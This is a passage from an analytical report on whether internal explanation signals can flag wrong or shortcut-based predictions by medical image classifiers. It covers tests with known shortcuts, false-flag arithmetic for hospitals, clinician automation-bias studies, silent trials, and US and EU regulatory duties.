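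where A_k(u, v) is the activation of channel k at position (u, v) and w_kc is its weight for class c. The sum of the map over all positions is therefore

Σ_(u,v) M_c(u, v) = HW × (z_c − b_c)

where HW is the number of positions, z_c is the logit and b_c is the constant. The map shows where in the image the logit came from, and its total contains nothing new. For this network, Grad-CAM gives the same map with negative values set to zero, up to a constant factor.

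A grid with two positions and two channels makes this concrete. The entries in the channel columns are activation times weight.

| X-ray and position | Lung-edge channel | Drain channel | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, upper chest | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| A, lower chest | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B, upper chest | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| B, lower chest | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Both maps add up to 4.0, and dividing by the two positions gives 2.0, the logit without its constant.

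This alone does not make enrichment redundant, because enrichment depends on where the evidence lies, not on how much there is. For positive predictions, its correlation with the margin was never stronger than 0.15. Enrichment failed because the evidence usually lies in the chest even for confident false positives, so its location was a poor indicator of correctness.

### Does the negative result carry over to internal profiles?

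The two-channel example is the best reason to think it might not. X-rays A and B have identical maps, logits and enrichment, but their relevance profiles are (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6). The map adds up the channels at each position, which loses the difference between a lung edge and a drain. PCX keeps that difference because it adds up the positions within each channel. A drain normally lies inside the chest region, so enrichment could not have revealed a network's reliance on one. Enrichment also has no reference set, so it measures whether the evidence is in the chest, but not whether the network usually reaches that diagnosis in that way. Paths and circuits can also include earlier layers, which contain information that the final map has lost.

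However, profiles may fail for the same reason that enrichment did. A false positive caused by a skin fold can have the usual channels and location, and its path and circuit could look normal. Even if a profile contains information that confidence lacks, it may not help, since enrichment was nearly independent of confidence and did not help.

The mix of findings could cause the same problem for any score that applies one rule to every diagnosis, including PCX's log-likelihood. A separate threshold for each diagnosis would reduce this problem, but it would not create a signal within a finding that had none.

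The study tested a cruder summary than internal profiles, so it doesn't show that internal profiles fail. Given its results and those on feature distances, though, a large improvement in finding ordinary errors is unlikely. Internal profiles are more promising for finding confident predictions based on a shortcut, which can't be flagged by low confidence.

### Test beds with known shortcuts

To test whether a score detects shortcut use, researchers need networks that are known to use a shortcut. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) provides breast MRI data for this purpose, from a collection of more than 900 cancer patients. In one version, every training and validation slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. Two networks reached 99% accuracy on the validation set but 52% and 55% on test patients without this pattern.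 Networks trained on ordinary random splits scored between 77% and 82%. In another version, the slices with tumours faced up and the others faced down, and test accuracy was 52%.

The scanner version is a realistic challenge because people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye. But as it stands, it is a poor test of out-of-pattern flags, because the shortcut is the network's usual pattern. A more useful version would break the link in many of the training slices, so that the network relied on the scanner for some predictions and the tumour for others. The researchers would then need to measure reliance on the scanner case by case.

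Another approach is to remove the part of the image where the disease should appear. Sourget and colleagues, whose masking study found better results without the lungs than with only the lungs, also trained networks on X-rays with a black box over the lungs. These networks still reached AUROCs of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, while a simple model that used only the patient's sex and birth year and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60. As expected, networks for detecting glaucoma in eye photographs did worse without the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease. They scored 0.58 without the disc and 0.78 with only the disc.

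If a classifier confidently and correctly predicts pneumonia on an X-ray with the lungs blacked out, it is very probably right for the wrong reason, and a good score should flag the prediction. However, the score might be reacting to the black box itself, so a fair comparison would include X-rays with an equally large box over an area that doesn't matter for the diagnosis. Doctors also need to check what remains visible, because fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask. For this reason, Sourget's team had a radiology resident read 75 test images under the different masks.

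### Failures in the frequency spectrum

An internal profile may also lack the information that explains a failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, from October 2026, argues that training makes networks less sensitive to differences in how an image was taken, so these differences may hardly appear in the activations even when they cause errors. Its method uses only the image. A Fourier transform splits each X-ray into coarse and fine patterns, and the method records their strength at each level of detail as a curve. It then groups X-rays with similarly shaped curves and combines all groups of fewer than ten images into one set of outliers.

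The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert to recognise three findings and tested them on three other collections. For collapsed areas of lung in MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was 0.739 overall but 0.530 among the outliers. For pleural effusion in the NIH collection, it was 0.835 overall but 0.645 among the outliers, while no group defined by age, sex or X-ray direction scored below 0.82. In two of the nine tests, both on PadChest, the network did slightly better on the outliers.

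The paper compares methods by the average absolute difference between the network's AUROC on outliers and its AUROC on all images. This difference is 0.103 for the spectral method and 0.077 for the Mahalanobis distance. The two methods differ more when the sign is kept, with AUROC lower on outliers by an average of 0.086 for the spectral method and 0.025 for the Mahalanobis distance. In four of the nine tests, the network had a higher AUROC on the Mahalanobis outliers than on all images.

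On new CheXpert images, the classifier did not clearly perform worse on the outliers than on the other groups, so an unusual spectrum is not a problem in itself. This is further evidence that distance inside a network is a poor guide to errors, though the groups of outliers may be small and the study has no confidence baseline. The method finds its groups without labels, but a hospital would need labels to learn whether the classifier did better or worse on a given group.

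### What a fair test would require

A convincing test of an internal score would meet five requirements:

1. *Fix the thresholds at the training hospital.* A hospital that has just installed a classifier has no labelled errors to tune on. Fixed thresholds can fail badly. At Stanford, the DenseNet in the external validation study detected 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4% at NIH, although it still ranked patients well. A threshold on an internal score could drift in the same way, so the test should report how many cases it flags at each hospital.
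2. *Compare with confidence.* The relevant result is the gain from adding the internal score to a detector that already uses confidence.
3. *Use matched images with and without the artefact.* These separate predictions that are right either way, right only with the artefact, wrong only with the artefact, and wrong either way. Flags based on internal computation should be most useful for predictions that depend on the artefact, whether right or wrong.
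4. *Report each finding separately.* This needs many cases. For an AUROC of 0.65, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.21 wide with 50 correct and 50 wrong predictions, and about 0.11 wide with 200 of each.
5. *Include a new hospital with expert labels.* The reversal in Hanoi would have been invisible at NIH alone.

A brief search in December 2026 found no study that meets all five, though it may have missed some. Chapagai and colleagues know of no earlier study that tested across hospitals whether explanations detect individual errors better than confidence does. The table shows to what extent the closest studies meet the five.

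| Study | Tests an internal score | Adds it to confidence | Matched images | Results per finding | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues | No, saliency maps | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthony and Kamnitsas | Yes | As a second filter | Yes | No | No |
| Anthony and colleagues | Yes | No | Recoloured artefacts only | No | No |
| Shin and Kim | Yes | Yes | No | No | No, everyday photographs |
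| *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* | Only for comparison | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Chapagai's team has released its code, trained networks and decision thresholds, so other researchers could add a relevance profile to the same experiment. They would also need pairs of X-rays with and without a drain or text marker. The image-editing methods used to measure reliance could produce these pairs if radiologists checked the results.

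## What a flag does in a clinic

A warning score that does well in such a test will help patients only if someone has time to follow up the flags and doing so leads to better decisions.

### How many flags are real

In a hypothetical hospital, 20 of every 1,000 studies get an out-of-pattern prediction. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of ordinary cases and 24.8% of out-of-pattern ones (the FPR95 of CAPS on retinal scans). It therefore flags 49 of the 980 ordinary cases and about 15 of the 20 out-of-pattern ones, so only about one flag in four is correct.

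| Out-of-pattern predictions per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Out-of-pattern predictions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% | 1 |
| 20 | 15 | 49 | 23% | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 45 | 63% | 25 |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because most cases are ordinary in every row. A hospital with few out-of-pattern predictions would mostly investigate false alarms, and it wouldn't know in advance which row applied to it. A similar problem affects *RadCoT*, a system that looks for errors in radiology reports. Its developers tested it on reports with unusually many errors, and project that a smaller share of its flags would be correct in routine practice.

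The table's detection rate is also optimistic, since CAPS got its 24.8% miss rate on diseases the network had never learned. At the 74.3% miss rate NERO had on GastroVision, the same 20 cases would produce only five true flags, and about one flag in ten would be real. A stricter threshold could help. If it accepted 99% of ordinary cases and still caught half of the unusual ones, there would be about ten true flags and ten false ones.

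Many networks also make more than one prediction per image. Chapagai and colleagues tested networks that checked most X-rays for 12 findings. If each of the 12 predictions had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, 46% of ordinary X-rays would get at least one. Scoring only the positive predictions would avoid most of these flags, but it would give no warning when a network missed a disease.

A prediction can be correctly flagged as out-of-pattern and still be the right diagnosis. Suppose 30% of out-of-pattern predictions are wrong, compared with 5% of ordinary ones. In the hospital with 20 out-of-pattern cases, the 64 flags would include about seven wrong predictions. The 1,000 studies would contain 55 wrong predictions, so about 48 would be unflagged.

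The hospital can set the rate of false flags using ordinary cases alone, but it needs confirmed examples of out-of-pattern predictions to learn how many the flag misses. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* describes a similar difficulty with a program that outlines the liver, studied using data from 73 sites in eight countries. Finding real failures by hand is slow because a good program seldom fails. An update to the program can make the old threshold unsuitable, and the search then has to start again.

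### Four ways to respond

A hospital could withhold the flagged prediction, send the study to a second reader, show the doctor what was unusual, or just log the flag for a later audit. The table uses the same 64 flags and assumes five minutes for a second reading and one minute for an explanation.

| Response | Extra work per 1,000 studies | Possible effect of a false flag on the patient |
|---|---|---|
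| Withhold the prediction | Doctors read 64 studies without the network's help | Loses a prediction that was probably correct |
| Second reader | 5.3 hours | Waits longer, and may have unnecessary tests |
| Show the reason | 1.1 hours | The doctor may doubt a correct prediction |
| Log for audit | None during care | None |

The second reader would spend about 21 minutes for each out-of-pattern prediction found and, with the error rates above, about 46 minutes for each wrong one. This could be worthwhile for a dangerous condition such as an untreated pneumothorax, but much less so for a finding that rarely changes treatment. Logging takes the least work, and a false flag can't harm the patient. But a true flag doesn't help the patient either, because the audit comes after the decision.

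Some groups of patients would probably get more false flags than others. For example, suppose 900 of the 980 ordinary cases come from groups that are well represented in the reference set, and 80 come from a group with few reference cases. If the method flags 36 of the 900 and 13 of the 80, the overall rate is still 5%, but it is 4% for the larger groups and 16% for the smaller one. Patients in the smaller group would lose the network's help four times as often if the clinic withheld flagged predictions. A second reading of flagged cases would delay these patients' results more often, but would also give them more careful attention.

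Patients with rare anatomy face a similar problem. Someone whose heart lies on the right side of the chest might get a flag on every follow-up X-ray. The hospital would need a way to record that a doctor has already checked the reason for the flag, or staff would repeat the check each time. It should also compare flag rates between patient groups before it lets flags affect care.

### Seeing the reason is not enough

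The best evidence on showing clinicians a model's bad reasoning comes from a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) had caused a patient's breathing failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73%. They then saw predictions from ordinary models and deliberately biased ones, such as a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models plainly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

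Ordinary predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' benefit with biased models ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

This result is discouraging for flags that come with an explanation, but nobody told the clinicians when a prediction was unusual. A flag could do so, for instance by stating that this prediction relied on bone density while typical pneumonia predictions rely on the lungs. No published study appears to have tested whether such a message works better. The blinded expert review of CAPS showed that a doctor can recognise some internal features, but it did not show that seeing them improves a diagnosis.

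Heatmaps add little even when the model is not biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

Working out what a classifier relies on takes much more than looking at one heatmap. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes an audit of five skin-lesion classifiers, two of them smartphone apps. For each photograph, an image generator produced one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. The researchers trained the generator to change only things that affected the classifier's output. In a randomised and blinded procedure, two dermatologists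 then independently noted how the two images differed in thousands of these pairs.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also use as a sign of melanoma. The background skin mattered too, but its effect varied between classifiers. Pinker images made the DeepDerm classifier more likely to predict "benign" and the Scanoma app more likely to predict "malignant". The researchers confirmed both effects by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. A doctor given an explanation that only names "pink skin" would therefore not know which way the prediction might be wrong.

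DeGrave recommends this method for large-scale audits, not for decisions about individual patients. With this method, a hospital could log flagged images for several months and have experts look for a common cause, which might lead to correcting the network in a way that helps later patients.

### Wrong predictions, false alarms and deferral

The case for withholding a prediction is that doctors find it hard to disregard one they have seen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from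 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real product, and the review warns against applying the exact figures to practice, but the results still show how much harm an unflagged error could do.

False alarms can also influence doctors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The study is only indirect evidence about flags, because the AI gave false diagnoses rather than false warnings about a diagnosis, but it suggests that hospitals should test flags on junior doctors as well as senior ones.

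The most relevant study of withholding is *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). It included 259 clinicians in nine US states and used 45 real cases of breathing failure, again with pneumonia, heart failure and COPD as the possible causes. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. The AI showed all its predictions to 125 of the clinicians. For the other 134, it withheld predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table gives the results, in percent, for the predictions that the system would withhold.

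| Measure | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40 | 55 | 41 |
| Needed treatments missed | 31 | 41 | 42 |

Withholding the prediction brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong prediction. So withholding a prediction does not return doctors to working as they do without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not. Clinicians may also have focused on the conditions whose predictions they could still see.

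Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also had more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

Withholding predictions would probably work less well if out-of-pattern flags decided which ones to withhold. Jabbour's team used the confirmed diagnoses to decide, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. In the worked example above, only 11% of flagged predictions are wrong, so withholding them would mostly hide correct predictions, and doctors might still undertreat.

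If a hospital withholds only positive predictions, a doctor who knows this rule can infer from a message that the prediction was withheld that the network predicted the disease. The doctor then has a positive prediction without any indication of its confidence.

### From stored images to patient care

Researchers usually test medical AI in stages. Retrospective validation applies a finished system to stored images. In silent running, the system processes new patients' images during normal care, but doctors don't see its output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that this stage also tests whether the required data arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. A reader study compares how doctors interpret selected cases with and without the system. Finally, in a prospective trial, doctors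 see the output during real care, and researchers measure whether decisions or patients' health improve.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* describes silent running in the UK's National Health Service. Radiologists could not see the output of a system for finding possible lung cancers, so it could neither bias them nor delay care. The hospital team later used the results to choose the system's settings. A hospital could also run flags silently to learn how many to expect each day and whether some scanners or patient groups produce more of them.

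Silent running has no agreed method yet. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against a diagnosis established in the clinic. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that there is little direct evidence on how organisations monitor or retire their models.

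Checking would take particularly long for out-of-pattern flags. In the worked example, about five of the 936 unflagged studies contain an out-of-pattern prediction, so an expert would have to examine about 200 of them to find one that the method missed. Each examination would also require testing what the network relied on.

Medical tests of internal signals have so far used stored images, usually from public collections. No published study appears to have tested one by running it silently in a clinic, in a reader study of its flags, or in a prospective trial. The external validation study of saliency maps was also retrospective. The project closest to routine use may be *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, which proposes using an ensemble of other models to monitor a brain-bleed detector case by case. It notes that few guidelines exist on how to tell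 doctors that a prediction is less certain.

Hospitals also can't compute an internal profile without access to the network's internals. DeGrave's team wanted to audit more skin classifiers, but the developers would not provide the trained weights. For commercial products, the manufacturer would usually have to build the flag or open the network to the hospital.

### What US and EU rules require

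In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates image-analysis software as a medical device. Some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review by Gorkem Durak, Ulas Bagci and colleagues, notes that the exemption excludes any software that analyses medical images, however well it explains its output. After sale, the medical device reporting rule requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. The FDA can also order manufacturers to conduct surveillance of certain higher-risk devices.

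In 2021 and 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. These encourage manufacturers to monitor products in use and to tell users about performance, limitations and, where appropriate, how the model works.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime and to report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Providers will have to monitor performance after sale, design the system so that users can interpret its output, and supply instructions on logging, human oversight and the system's limitations. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

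None of these rules requires checking the computation behind each prediction. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but Durak and colleagues point out in their review that this right does not cover medical devices. They add that the EU's data protection law does not create a general right to a technical explanation either.

Incident reports are also unlikely to reveal shortcuts that still produce correct answers. The manufacturer of a network that relies on drains would have nothing to report until the network missed a case in a patient without a drain, and even then the report might describe only a missed diagnosis. Manufacturers could find the problem earlier if they monitored out-of-pattern flags, provided that the drain was not already part of the normal pattern.
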